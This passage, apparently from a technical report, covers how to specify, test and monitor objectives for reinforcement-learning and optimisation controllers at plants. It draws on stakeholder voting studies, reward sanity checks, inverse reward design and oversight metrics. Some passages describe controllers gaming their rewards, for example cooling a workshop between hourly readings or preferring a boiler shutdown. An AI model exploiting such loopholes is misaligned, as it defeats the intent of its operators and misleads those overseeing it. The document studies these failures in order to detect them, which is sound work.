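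An optimiser can leave a plant's neighbours worse off than the old operating rules did, even if it never breaches the permit. Suppose the permit allows 45 decibels at the plant's boundary at night, but for the past decade the engines rarely went above 38 under the old rules. No law guaranteed the neighbours that quiet. An optimiser with the permit as its only noise constraint will run the engines at up to 45 decibels whenever electricity prices make night running profitable. A small penalty for noise below the limit would give the neighbours some protection, though someone would have to put a price on that noise.

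Turning every value into a scored term doesn't solve the problem either. Laufer and colleagues note that if safety were a carmaker's only objective, the best car would never move. In practice, an objective may need both a limit on harm that no saving can override and a penalty for harm below that limit.

Accountability also depends on whether outsiders can find out what the experts chose. A formula that leaves out working conditions at a supplier looks the same whether its author forgot them or deliberately ignored them. Gilbert and colleagues propose Reward Reports, documents in which designers record the measures they considered, why they chose the final ones, and when they will revise them. Outside auditors could then check these choices, and people could challenge them in court. This would make the engineer more accountable, but the neighbours would still learn about the noise weight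 only after someone had set it.

Experts should therefore decide which plans are possible and safe and predict their effects, while the people who bear those effects should have some say in the trade-offs. Finding a method that achieves this is harder.

### Showing people the options first

One method is to compute a Pareto set and show it to stakeholders before anyone fixes the weights. They can then compare outcomes without judging coefficients. The figures below are invented and describe a district like Boston's.

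| Timetable | Yearly saving (million dollars) | Pupils starting between 8 and 9 a.m. | Pupils whose start moves by over an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 0 | 35% | 0% |
| Modest change | 4 | 44% | 12% |
| Radical change | 12 | 55% | 50% |

None of the three timetables beats another on every measure, so all three are in the Pareto set. A parent can see that the modest plan gives up 8 million dollars a year compared with the radical one, and argue about whether the smaller disruption is worth that amount.

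Without the last column, the radical plan is best on both remaining measures, so the Pareto set contains only that plan, and an analyst could honestly report no trade-off. Showing people a Pareto set therefore helps only with goals that somebody has already measured. It will omit any objective that experts forget to list, so the first consultation should cover which columns the table needs.

The real Boston tool could find timetables on this kind of frontier. In Route Fifty's *How One City Saved $5 Million by Routing School Buses* (2019), a district official calls it "really eye opening" to see how a policy changes cost, equity and the number of pupils affected. According to the article, clear figures did not make the changes popular. Officials had been able to explore the trade-offs, but most families first saw the consequences when the district published a finished timetable.

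District-wide averages would probably not have been enough for families, because a parent wants to know when her own children will start and finish school. Goodman suggests a tool that shows how changing the result for one person or neighbourhood would affect everyone else. A factory equivalent would show the night shift the temperature at its own end of the building and the cost of raising it by a degree.

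Whoever chooses the shortlist also has considerable power. A Pareto set for six goals may contain thousands of plans, and people can compare only a few. If an engineer picks five plans that all run the engines at night, the neighbours can say which of the five they prefer, but they can't choose a plan that keeps the engines off at night.

### Letting learned models vote

WeBuildAI goes further and puts stakeholders' preferences directly into the decision rule. Lee and colleagues tested it with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. Staff chose the recipient for each donation, often by convenience, and 20% of the recipients got 70% of the donations. Sending food to the neediest recipients could mean longer drives, and the staff didn't know how to balance need against distance.

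Over a year, the researchers worked with 23 participants from four groups: staff, recipient organisations, volunteers and donors. They used eight factors that earlier interviews had suggested, including travel time, the local poverty rate and the time since a recipient's last donation. Each participant went through up to three steps:

1. In 40 to 50 comparisons, the participant chose which of two invented recipients should get a donation, and a program inferred how much weight they gave each factor.
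2. The participant wrote an explicit scoring rule for the same factors.
3. The participant looked at graphs of both models and the cases where they disagreed, and picked the one that better represented their beliefs.

The inferred model scores each recipient by a weighted sum of factors. The program assumes that people choose the higher-scoring recipient, with some random error, and looks for the weights that best fit their answers.

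Of the 15 participants who finished all the steps, ten preferred the inferred model and five preferred their own rule. For the 14 with complete results, the inferred models matched an average of 83% of new choices, compared with 78% for the explicit rules. So an inferred model that votes on someone's behalf will choose differently from them about one time in six, although some of these mismatches may be due to the person answering inconsistently.

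When a donation arrives, all 23 models rank the possible recipients, and the Borda rule combines the rankings. With m options, an option gets m − 1 points for each first place, m − 2 for each second place, and so on down to zero for last. Participants also discussed how much say each group should have, and on average they gave 46% of the votes to staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. If each group's votes are split evenly among its members, a staff member gets about 15 votes out of 100 and a recipient organisation gets 3. The participants gave the most influence to the people who knew the operation best, which supports part of the case for relying on experts.

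The researchers then ran the system on 1,760 past donations.

| | Dispatchers | Combined models |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality of donations (0 is equal, 100 is all to one recipient) | 68 | 42 |
| Share going to the least-served half of recipients | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate where recipients are | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance (miles) | 6.15 | 5.5 |

The combined models did better on both equity and distance. Choosing recipients at random would have spread donations even more evenly, with an inequality of 32, but would not have favoured poorer areas.

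These results don't show how much of the improvement came from participation. The researchers compared the system with dispatchers who sometimes handled over 100 donations a day and tended to remember recent recipients. A formula written by the staff alone might have done just as well, but the researchers did not test one. They also ran the system only on past records and included only some of the practical limits dispatchers faced.

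There is better evidence that taking part was worthwhile in itself. Staff had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but the volunteers' models varied, and some gave recipients' needs as much weight as distance. Staff also discovered that they disagreed among themselves about poverty and the size of recipient organisations. A plant team could learn similar things from a few afternoons of comparisons, whether or not it uses the models' votes to make decisions.

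The method of asking also affected the answers. One employee prioritised poverty and income when she wrote a scoring rule, but travel time when she made comparisons, because the comparisons reminded her of daily operations. She eventually chose the model based on her comparisons. An engineer who used only one method would have recorded different values depending on which method it was, and would have had no reason to doubt them.

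The people who eat the donated food had no models of their own. Staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them, because the charity had no contact details for them and the researchers thought these people knew too little about how donations are allocated. All but one of the participants were white. Lee and colleagues acknowledged both gaps and planned to recruit more widely.

In an industrial version, neighbours couldn't rank chiller settings, so engineers would have to describe each plan by its effects, such as litres of water, noise at night and cost. Those descriptions would depend on the engineers' own predictions, so an error in the predictions would mislead every voter in the same way.

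### Combining preferences that conflict

Any voting rule has to settle disagreements, and the result can depend on details that seem unimportant. Suppose three workers and two neighbours vote on when a plant should run its engines. The workers prefer the night, when fewer of them are on site, and the neighbours prefer the day. With two options, first place earns one point, so the night plan wins 3 to 2.

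Now the optimiser adds a second daytime plan with more engine starts, which everybody likes less than the first one.

| | Three workers | Two neighbours | Borda total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night plan | 1st | 3rd | 6 |
| Day plan | 2nd | 1st | 7 |
| Day plan with more starts | 3rd | 2nd | 2 |

The original day plan now wins, although nobody has changed their mind. A hopeless option had a similar effect when the manager described comfort as twice as important as cost. The effect matters more here because an optimiser can generate thousands of similar plans, so how it produces options can influence the vote.

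Rankings also don't record how strongly people feel, so a neighbour who can't sleep has no more influence than a worker who finds the engines slightly annoying. Asking people how strongly they feel would give them a reason to exaggerate. The alternative is to let the team judge who suffers more, but voting was supposed to keep the team from making that kind of value judgement.

Blair, Larson and Law (2024), in *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment*, warn that averaging many people's feedback can suppress minority views, so they learn a separate reward model for each person through conversation. In one experiment, the system shows the user varied clips of a simulated farmer picking apples on a grid where neighbours own some of the trees, and the user explains in a few sentences whether the farmer acts respectfully. A language model suggests what the user's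 judgement might depend on and what else to consider, such as whether the farmer steals apples. The user then gives feedback on the cases where the system's predictions are least certain.

In two studies with 30 participants in total, people defined good behaviour in widely varying ways, and the system captured their individual definitions significantly more accurately than simpler systems did. This is useful for people who can recognise a bad outcome but couldn't write a formula. However, the system's suggestions might create concerns as well as reveal them, much like the checklists of objectives that business students ticked. The method also leaves the conflict between people's definitions unresolved, because a plant can run only one plan at a time even if each person has an accurate reward model.

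### Consultation that changes little

A more basic criticism of participation in AI is that it is often unclear what participants can change. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) describes current practice as a largely unaccountable mixture of approaches with no shared principles. *The Right to AI* (2025) warns that repeated consultation without tangible results may tire people out.

Boston illustrates the complaint. The district's survey on school start times drew more than 10,000 responses, and WBUR reports that respondents overwhelmingly preferred a start between 8 and 8:30. After publishing the timetable, the district suggested after-school programmes, letters to employers and transfers to other schools, but did not offer to rerun the program for any school. One father called the policy a "fait accompli". Two weeks of protest then achieved what the 17 meetings had not, and parents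 probably learned to put their effort into protests instead of meetings.

A plant team can check its consultation by comparing the objective from before it with the one from after. If no term, weight or limit has changed, the team should be able to explain why. One possible reason is that the participants confirmed a good draft. WeBuildAI passes this check more easily than a public meeting does, because each person's model counts in every ranking. The researchers still chose the final list of factors, and a human dispatcher makes the final decision, as most participants wanted.

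Time is another obstacle to taking part. Eight of the 23 participants in Pittsburgh dropped out after the early sessions because their schedules or jobs changed, even though the researchers paid 10 dollars an hour. Shift workers, who are often the people a production schedule affects most, would find it at least as hard to attend. A consultation held at two in the afternoon will mainly reach the day shift.

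## How can an objective be tested before the system runs?

Finding a fault in an objective by running a plant on it is expensive, but no standard test exists for finding it beforehand. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) lists the lack of robust measures for judging a reward function as one difficulty in designing one for self-driving cars, and calls for a validation framework. Researchers have proposed several partial tests. Some need only pencil and paper, while others need a simulator, an expert's time, or both.

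### Eight checks, mostly on paper

Knox and colleagues drew up eight "sanity checks", some of which exposed the driving rewards that tolerated crashes. Of the eight, only the search for loopholes needs a trained controller.

Suppose the engineer at the invented heating plant drafts a reward for one-day runs. It subtracts the cost of energy and maintenance, 5 euros per degree-hour of shortfall, and 1 euro per machine start. It adds 4 euros whenever the storage tank fills. An emergency shutdown of the boiler costs 40 euros and ends the run.

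| Check | Question to ask | Answer for the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Does a term reward a way of running the plant instead of a result? | Yes, the bonus for filling the tank |
| Order of preference | Does the formula rank two days as everybody would? | No, a shutdown can beat an ordinary day |
| Risk tolerance | How often may the bad outcome happen before the old rules score better? | Far too often |
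| Loopholes | Does a trained controller gain by doing something undesirable? | Unknown until training |
| Missing outcomes | Which results does the formula ignore? | Noise at night, among others |
| Double counting | Do two terms measure the same result? | Yes, maintenance and starts both cover wear |
| Trial and error | Did anyone change the reward to make training go better? | Ask the engineer |
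| Incomplete description | Has the team written down the reward, discount factor, length of a step and what ends a run? | The discount factor and step length are missing |

A reward that fails any of the first four checks has a fault, while failing one of the others is only a warning to investigate further.

It takes a minute to check whether the formula ranks outcomes in the right order. Suppose an ordinary day costs 100 euros under the formula. If the boiler shuts down at noon, the morning costs 50 euros and the penalty adds 40, for a total of 90. The formula therefore ranks the shutdown day above the ordinary day. The engineer raises the penalty to 500 euros, which puts the two days in the right order.

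The risk check shows that 500 is still low. It compares a safe default with a gamble that can succeed or fail. The old rules cost 100 euros a day for certain. The new controller costs 90 euros on a good day and 545 if the boiler shuts down at noon (45 for the morning and 500 for the penalty). If q is the chance of a shutdown, the two are equal when

90(1 − q) + 545q = 100,

which gives a q of about 2.2%, or eight shutdowns a year. The manager may have had no opinion on whether the penalty should be 500 euros, but she will have one on eight shutdowns a year. If she would accept one a year in return for saving 10 euros a day, the penalty should be about 3,700 euros.

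To look for loopholes, the engineer trains a controller in simulation and watches for odd behaviour. The controller might, for example, let the workshop cool between the hourly temperature readings and reheat it just before each one. The engineer then edits the run as little as possible to keep the temperature steady, and scores both versions. The steady version is better, but it scores lower because it uses more gas and has the same recorded shortfall, which shows that the objective has a loophole.

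Double counting is harder to fix than to find, because overlapping terms rarely match exactly. Knox and colleagues give the example of a car whose reward penalises both collisions and repair bills. Each penalty covers something the other doesn't, since collisions hurt people and hard driving wears out parts without any collision. They suggest splitting the collision penalty into harm to people, harm to other property and repairs, then dropping the repairs, which the repair bills already cover. The plant engineer could similarly keep the maintenance cost and reduce the price of a start so that it covers only effects other than wear.

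Knox and colleagues accept trial and error for adjusting hints that the engineer keeps separate from the main reward, and when watching the behaviour changes the designer's idea of the task. For example, if the manager sees a simulated weekend and realises that she minds engines starting on Sundays, the engineer should add a term for it. But raising a weight in the main reward because the learning program then trains faster changes the task without bringing it closer to what she wants.

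The last check covers four items, and each can change which behaviour scores best, as the discount factor did in Darmstadt. Only one of the ten driving papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely described all four thoroughly.

These checks depend on someone choosing cases that reveal faults. An engineer thinks of comparing a boiler shutdown with an ordinary day because everybody knows a shutdown is bad. Knox and colleagues used such checks to find faults in finished rewards, but did not test whether designers who use them write better rewards.

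### Comparing rankings of whole runs

A more systematic version of the second check takes a dozen runs, asks the expert to rank them, and compares her ranking with the formula's. She doesn't need to understand the formula or put a price on anything. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn the comparison into a single number, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient:

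σ = (P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)].

P is the number of pairs of runs that the expert and the formula rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs that only the formula scores as equal, and Y₀ is the number that only the expert scores as equal. The result is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones.

In an invented example, the manager ranks four days at the heating plant, and the engineer scores them with two candidate formulas. The scores are total costs in euros, so lower is better.

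| Day | Manager's rank | Formula X | Formula Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm, two starts | 1 | 95 | 90 |
| Warm, three starts | 2 | 94 | 95 |
| Cold morning | 3 | 110 | 110 |
| Emergency shutdown | 4 | 600 | 105 |

The four days form six pairs. Formula X orders five of them as the manager does and reverses the two warm days, so its coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Formula Y also gets 0.67, but it reverses the cold morning and the emergency shutdown. An optimiser using Formula X might start a machine one more time than necessary, while one using Formula Y might shut down the boiler to avoid a cold morning.

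The coefficient counts every reversed pair equally, however much it matters. Muslimani and colleagues apply it to the driving reward that would send out a car with a one-in-ten chance of crashing. Only one pair is reversed, so the coefficient is again 0.67, although that reversal would put a dangerous car on the road. A plant team should therefore look at every reversed pair, or at least ask the expert which reversals would alarm her.

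Ties cost less than reversals. If Formula X gave the two warm days equal scores, its coefficient would be 5/√(6 × 5), or 0.91.

Rescaling a reward by a positive factor doesn't change the coefficient. Muslimani and colleagues prove that, for runs that continue indefinitely, potential-based hints don't change it either, provided the runs being compared start from the same conditions. The heating plant's manager should therefore compare days that begin with the same amount of heat in the tank, which is also fairer to her.

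The choice of runs matters more than their number. Twelve days of normal operation may give a coefficient of 1 without testing how the formula scores a shutdown. Muslimani and colleagues recommend runs that differ clearly in behaviour, and got theirs from partly trained controllers with different rewards. In their test task, the small Hungry Thirsty grid, coefficients from 12 runs were highly correlated with those from 1,200, but a plant can go wrong in many more ways.

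### What the coefficient did for eleven practitioners

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 people who had studied, researched or worked with reinforcement learning. Each participant received a ranking of 12 runs, supposedly from a domain expert, and repeatedly chose which of two rewards fit the ranking better. They always saw the rewards and the ranked runs, and sometimes also saw the coefficient, with or without a chart of how the two rankings differed.

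| | Rewards only | With coefficient | With coefficient and chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices of the better reward | 65% | 93% | 95% |
| Workload (1 to 7) | 3.19 | 1.96 | 1.83 |

The paper reports that choices improved by 41% relative to the original 65%, and that workload fell by a factor of 1.5. 82% of participants preferred having the coefficient, and without it, 55% did no better than guessing. Three people made perfect choices with no help, so not everyone needs it. Two participants disliked getting the number without the chart because it hid too much detail, a sensible complaint given the two formulas above.

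The researchers produced the ranking from the task's own measure of success, the time spent not hungry, instead of asking an expert. They then judged the participants' choices by the same measure. The study therefore shows that the coefficient helps people find a reward that fits a correct ranking. A real manager may rank runs inconsistently or overlook something, and Muslimani and colleagues warn that the coefficient could then mislead the people designing the reward. Participants also chose between finished rewards instead of writing one, and their recorded times didn't include ranking the runs.

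All of this concerns one gridworld and one set of preferences. The method should still transfer to a plant better than most methods, because a manager can rank a few simulated days in an afternoon. The night-shift operator could rank them too, either with her or, preferably, separately.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

Every test so far uses situations that somebody thought of. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) addresses the situations nobody considered. It treats the written reward as evidence about the intended one, and assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work well in the conditions they have in mind. Good test results in those conditions are therefore little evidence that the reward will work in others.

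The method gives each possible set of intended weights w a probability:

P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w).

Here w̃ is the set of weights the designer wrote, and M̃ is the environment she wrote them for, such as the simulated plant and the days she tested. P(w) is the probability that w is the intended set of weights, before anyone sees the written reward. The vector φ̃ holds the average totals, such as energy and machine starts, that result when the optimiser follows the written weights in that environment. The product w·φ̃ measures how good those results are by the intended weights, and β measures how reliable the designer is. Z(w) sums the same exponential over every reward she could have written, so an intended reward gets no advantage just because everything scores well under it.

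At the heating plant, for example, the engineer tests her reward on a day when the choice is between Plan A, which is warm, and Plan B, which is cheaper but falls 3 degree-hours short. Each start is priced at 1 euro, and she can price a degree-hour at 5 or 10 euros. She chooses 5, which selects Plan B. In this example, β is 0.2.

If she means 5 euros, Plan B costs 101 and Plan A 102. Writing 10 by mistake would cost her only 1 euro more, so her chance of writing 5 under the model is 55%. If she means 10 euros, Plan B costs 116 and Plan A still costs 102. Writing 5 would then cost her 14 euros more, so its chance is only 5.7%. If both meanings were equally likely at the start, the probability that she means 5 after she writes 5 is 55/(55 + 5.7), or about 91%.

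The plant also has an emergency diesel generator, which the reward doesn't mention. Neither plan uses it, and no reward the engineer could have written would lead to a plan that uses diesel in the test, whether or not the manager minds the fumes. The test therefore doesn't change the probability that she minds them.

Now the gas supply fails, and the controller can either run the generator for four hours or let the workshop get cold. The table gives the total cost in euros, with each degree-hour priced at 5 euros.

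| | If diesel is harmless | If an hour of diesel counts as 100 euros |
|---|---|---|
| Run the generator | 90 | 490 |
| Let the workshop get cold | 110 | 110 |

An optimiser that takes the written reward literally runs the generator. The optimiser designed by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues samples plausible weights and picks the plan with the best worst-case result across the sample, so it leaves the generator off. If the manager wouldn't have minded the diesel, she loses 20 euros through this caution and the workshop is cold.

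Comparing worst cases also requires a reference point, because the zero of a reward scale is arbitrary. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results by measuring each run against the average run in the designer's environment. For a plant, a typical day under the reference controller would be a natural choice.

"Inverse Reward Design" tests its method on a simulated robot crossing a grid. The designer had planned for grass, dirt and a target, but the test maps also contained lava. Robots that followed the reward as written often drove into the lava, while those using inverse reward design mostly went round it. The method worked even when the robot had no label for lava and received only 50 numbers describing each square, because lava produced unfamiliar numbers. It worked much less well when a classifier first sorted every square into grass, dirt or target, because the classifier sometimes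 labelled lava as a target and its output no longer showed that the terrain was new. A plant that stores only "normal" or "fault" for each machine may lose evidence of new conditions in the same way.

In another version, two sensors agreed in the designer's environment but disagreed later, and the robot chose the target that both sensors detected. The chiller plant had a similar problem, as its two water sensors differed by 2 °F. A cautious optimiser would have picked a setting that met the managers' limit on both readings.

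The method has serious limits. It avoids unforeseen outcomes even when they are good, because it can't tell them from bad ones. It represents rewards as weighted sums, and it can't infer an intention that lies outside the set of rewards it considers. It also has to solve many planning problems, which is slow for a large plant. The experiments involved no human designers, so they don't show whether the model fits the mistakes engineers really make.

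A plant team can use the idea without the mathematics. After the simulated tests, the engineer lists every measured quantity that hardly varied. The tests don't show whether the weights on those quantities are right, including any weight of zero, so the controller should switch back to the old rules when one of the quantities starts to change.

### Searching for situations that expose the reward

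Inverse reward design leaves the uncertainty in place and plans around it. He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, use the same kind of inference to decide what to ask the designer next. Their method has five steps:

1. The designer writes a reward that works in the situations she has seen.
2. The program infers which intended rewards are plausible.
3. It examines many other simulated situations and estimates how much her answer about each would narrow the possibilities.
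4. It shows her the most informative situation and what the current reward would do there.
5. She revises the reward, and the cycle repeats.

For a new situation M, the program calculates the information gain,

f(M) = H(now) − expected H(after her answer about M),

where H is the entropy, a measure of how widely the probability is spread over possible rewards. A situation in which every plausible reward leads to the same behaviour has no gain.

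The hardest conditions are often poor tests of an objective because they leave the optimiser little choice. In the coldest week of the year, the heating plant may have to run both boilers at full capacity whatever the price of a degree-hour, so testing on that week can't show whether the price is right. In a mild week with erratic electricity prices, the optimiser has more choice, and two plausible rewards may lead to very different schedules.

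He and Dragan tried the method on a simulated car that had to move to the leftmost lane among other cars and obstacles. With simulated designers, the method improved the reward faster than showing random situations or the most crowded ones. In one revealing case, the car crashed on a fairly empty road with two other vehicles. The researchers then asked 14 robotics experts to write rewards over four rounds, and judged the results by seven rules, including ones on collisions, leaving the road and stopping. The experts' rewards led to the fewest violations when the program had chosen the situations by information gain.

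A simpler program could look only for situations that break the rules, and He and Dragan say that companies commonly do this. They argue that it misses subtle failures. In some of the situations that the experts rated worst, the car narrowly avoided a collision and broke no rule. Such a program would also pass a plant schedule that keeps the temperature 0.1 °C above its lower limit all day, which an operator would want to know about.

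The experts all came from the researchers' own institution, and the driving task was simple, with only six terms in its reward. The program also needs a large collection of situations that includes those the real system will face. These are easier to collect for a plant with ten years of weather, price and order records than for a car on open roads, though the plant's records won't cover products introduced later. The program also needs a lot of computation, because it solves a planning problem for each plausible reward in each candidate situation.

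Engineers who find it hard to write a single reward that covers every condition can write several. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* accepts rewards that each work in only one situation, an approach it takes from *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018). A plant engineer could write one reward for a winter week and another for a summer shutdown, and the program would treat each as separate evidence about the same intention.

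### Training on tests instead of a reward

The seven driving rules were used only to judge the finished rewards. In *Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control*, Yu, Wu and Ke (2026) let the designer supply tests instead of a reward. A pass-fail test checks whether a whole run is acceptable in one respect. An indicative test gives a number that helps the program learn, such as the average temperature.

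The program compares two runs in a fixed order:

1. If both pass every pass-fail test, they tie.
2. Otherwise, the run that passes more tests wins.
3. If the numbers are equal, the program looks at the individual tests, starting with the one that runs have passed least often.
4. If that doesn't decide it, the program compares the indicative results, starting with the measure that has improved least so far.

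The method learns a score for whole runs from many such comparisons, divides that score into rewards for each step, and trains a controller on those rewards. The designer never sets a weight, and she is less tempted to grade individual moments because the tests apply to whole runs.

Tests can also select compromises that a weighted sum can't. No positive weights would select Plan C, the 94-euro compromise at the heating plant. But if the manager allows at most 95 euros, 2 degree-hours and five starts, Plan C meets all three limits, while Plan A is too expensive and Plan B is too cold.

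However, a plan that cost 85 euros, with 1 degree-hour and three starts, would only tie with Plan C, although it is better in every respect. The program ranks all runs that pass every test equally, even if one is cheaper. Yu and colleagues present this as an advantage, since people often look for a solution that is good enough on every goal, but a plant manager with an energy budget may still want the cheaper plan.

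Counting passes also reintroduces weights, because a goal split into three tests counts three times. The count can also rank runs badly early in training, if no run passes every test. A run that meets the limits on energy use and number of starts but ends in an emergency shutdown has two passes, so it beats a run that passes only the test for avoiding a shutdown. Limits that protect people or equipment should therefore stay outside the count, as hard constraints.

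Yu and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots, where it matched or beat hand-written rewards with their main learning algorithm. With another standard algorithm, it did well on some tasks and clearly worse on others. In one task, a two-legged robot had to run while keeping its body upright and above a certain height. The hand-written reward gave height three times the weight of uprightness, but the robot trained on it stayed upright and failed to meet the height requirement. The robot trained on tests met both requirements at the same speed, but moved less steadily.

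The tests in these experiments used only quantities that already appeared in the hand-written rewards, so the researchers did not have to work out what to measure, which is often the difficult part in a plant. But the format suits managers like those in the Trane trials, who could recognise a violation but could not quantify how bad it was. Yu and colleagues also cite a 2022 proposal to refine rewards for production systems until they pass every test case. Even a team that keeps an ordinary reward can write such tests before training and use them to judge the result.

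### Measuring the distance between two rewards

A team may have two candidate formulas, perhaps from different engineers, and want to know whether the difference matters. Comparing the numbers directly is misleading. Multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change the system's behaviour, but rewards of 0.001 and −0.001 lead to opposite behaviour even though they are almost equal.

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced a measure called EPIC, which avoids training a controller. It first converts each reward to a standard form that removes potential-based hints. It then calculates the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over many possible steps, and converts it to a distance:

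distance = √[(1 − ρ)/2].

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

EPIC ignores how the plant behaves, so it may compare rewards for steps that can't happen, such as a tank going from 20 to 90 °C in three minutes. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that a learned reward can be badly wrong on steps unlike those in its training data, and its own measure, DARD, takes account of which steps are possible. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, also use the plant's behaviour, and add a stronger guarantee. Let J₁(π) be the average return of policy π under the first reward, and d the distance between the two rewards. If the second reward scores policy π₂ at least as high as π₁, then

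J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (best J₁ − worst J₁) × d,

where U is a constant. The left-hand side is what the first reward loses if an optimiser follows the second. Skalse and colleagues also prove a matching lower limit on the worst possible loss, so a small distance is both necessary and sufficient for that loss to be small. The proofs cover finite environments, and a large U would make the guarantee weak in practice.

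They compared the measures on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. The correlation with the actual loss was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a comparable version of their own measure. On a simulated robot arm, their measure put five rewards in the expected order, but sampling noise distorted the distances. The estimated distance between a reward and an equivalent version of it was about 0.9, when it should have been 0. Engineers can use such estimates to rank candidates, but shouldn't rely heavily on a single value.

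Plant data also covers only a small share of the possible steps, since operators avoid most of the others. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) addresses this problem.

None of these measures can show whether either reward is right. If two engineers both forget about noise, the distance between their formulas may be zero. The measures are useful for checking that a simplified formula still means the same as the original, or that a drafting tool's version matches the engineer's.

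### Which gap each test can reveal

Different tests can reveal that the expert's description doesn't match what she wants, that the formula doesn't match her description, or that other stakeholders want something different.

| Test | Expert's words and wishes | Formula and expert's words | Expert and other stakeholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight checks | Partly, through missing outcomes | Yes | Only if someone raises their concerns |
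| Ranking whole runs | Yes | Yes | Only if they rank runs too |
| Inverse reward design | Marks where a gap could be | Marks where a gap could be | No |
| Assisted reward design | Yes | Yes | Only if they take part |
| Pass-fail tests | Only if she also watches the runs | Yes | Only if they write tests |
| Distance between rewards | No | Only with a trusted second formula | Only if each group has its own formula |

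When the expert's ranking disagrees with the formula, the coefficient doesn't show which gap is responsible, so the engineer has to ask. If the manager looks at a reversed pair and says the formula doesn't match her instructions, the engineer corrects the formula. If she says she had never thought about Sundays, her instructions were incomplete. The right-hand column of the table depends almost entirely on who takes part.

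A side effect that the simulator omits can go undetected by every test in the table. Suppose a simulated cooling plant calculates temperatures and electricity but not the water its towers evaporate. Two runs that differ only in water use look identical, so the manager ranks them as equal. A pass-fail test has no water figure to check. Assisted reward design can search every simulated summer without finding a drought, and a distance between two rewards covers only the quantities in the simulation. Inverse reward design avoided unlabelled lava because the robot's sensors registered something unfamiliar, but this simulator produces no water data in which anything unfamiliar could appear.

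Better results on these tests may make the omission harder to notice, because a reward that passes all of them looks finished. The check for missing outcomes can still catch it, because it doesn't depend on what the simulator calculates, but only if somebody remembers the water. An operator who has seen the towers run in August is probably the person most likely to remember it, so the engineer can ask her what the simulator leaves out before anyone ranks the runs.

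## How is an objective monitored and revised in operation?

Once a controller runs the real plant, effects appear that the simulator left out, such as evaporation from cooling towers, bearing wear and people getting cold. Someone has to measure these effects, work out whether the objective caused them and, if so, revise it without making something else worse.

### From advice to control

Teams usually hand control of a plant to the optimiser in stages. At first the optimiser only recommends settings. Then it controls the plant within tight limits, and software restores the old rules if a reading leaves its permitted range. Later the team widens the limits. Google followed the first two steps with its data-centre cooling.

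While the optimiser only gives advice, an operator reads each recommendation before it is carried out. A missing constraint does the least harm if it is found at this stage, because before anyone starts boiler 2, the operator can point out that it needs an hour's rest. But the plant follows her choices, so the team never sees what the rejected advice would have done. The team also misses effects that build up, such as a tank that drains a little further with each small change. A high acceptance rate is weak evidence that the objective is right. Google's operators found the recommendations laborious to carry out, and a tired operator may accept everything.

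Limited control shows how decisions build on one another, and each fallback points to conditions that the controller could not handle. But fallbacks can distort the reported savings. Suppose the invented heating plant runs for 100 winter days. The old rules cost 100 euros a day on 90 mild days and 200 on ten cold ones, an average of 110. The new controller costs 90 euros a day on the mild days, and the old rules take over on every cold day. Comparing the controller's 90 euros with the old average of 110 gives an apparent saving of 18%. The controller saves 10% on the days it runs, and the plant as a whole saves 8%.

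Wider limits take the plant into conditions where nobody has compared the score with the outcome. It helps to widen one limit at a time so that the team can tell which change caused a problem. It also helps to decide beforehand what would justify the next step. A better score isn't enough on its own, because a controller with a faulty objective would also raise its score.

Each stage also has to last long enough to reveal slow effects. The Darmstadt controller, whose results appeared in 2026, ran the real plant for only three days, which is far too short to show whether the machines would wear out sooner under its control.

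### Measures outside the objective

A team therefore needs measures that matter for supervising the system but are not part of the optimiser's reward. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022) call these "oversight metrics" in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*. They ask designers to explain why the reward omits each one and why somebody must still watch it.

For the heating plant, a list might look like this.

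| Measure | Fault it could reveal | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|
| Operators' overrides | A missing goal or missing information | Days |
| Complaints about cold | A badly placed sensor, or too low a price on shortfall | Days to months |
| Electricity used in the workshop | Staff plugging in their own heaters | Weeks |
| Condition of bearings at inspection | Too low a price on machine starts | Years |
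| Audit by someone outside the team | A goal that nobody listed | A year |

The workshop's electricity use is on the list because people adapt to a controller. AIhub's *Designing societally beneficial reinforcement learning systems* (2022) gives the example of a smart thermostat. As it changes the temperature, occupants may dress differently and other appliances may use more electricity, and these changes can affect the temperature it measures. In the workshop, cold staff might bring in fan heaters. The temperature sensor then reads higher, the controller burns less gas, and its score improves because the staff are heating the workshop with electricity.

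Gilbert and colleagues call such effects exogenous feedback, meaning that the surroundings change in response to the system in ways its designers left out of the reward. They consider this unavoidable in practice because no reward or planning horizon can cover everything a system influences.

If a team adds a measure of complaints to the objective and managers are judged by the score, managers gain by making it harder to complain, and the team loses an independent check. A team that moves a measure into the objective should find another to keep outside it.

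Complaints are also too few for quick conclusions. Suppose a plant normally gets four a month, arriving at random, and gets six in the month after a change. An ordinary month would bring six or more about 21% of the time, so this is weak evidence of a real increase. If the higher rate continues for six months, the total is 36 instead of the usual 24, and a total that high would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. A team that reviews its controller monthly could therefore miss a 50% increase in complaints for half a year.

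### What an override means

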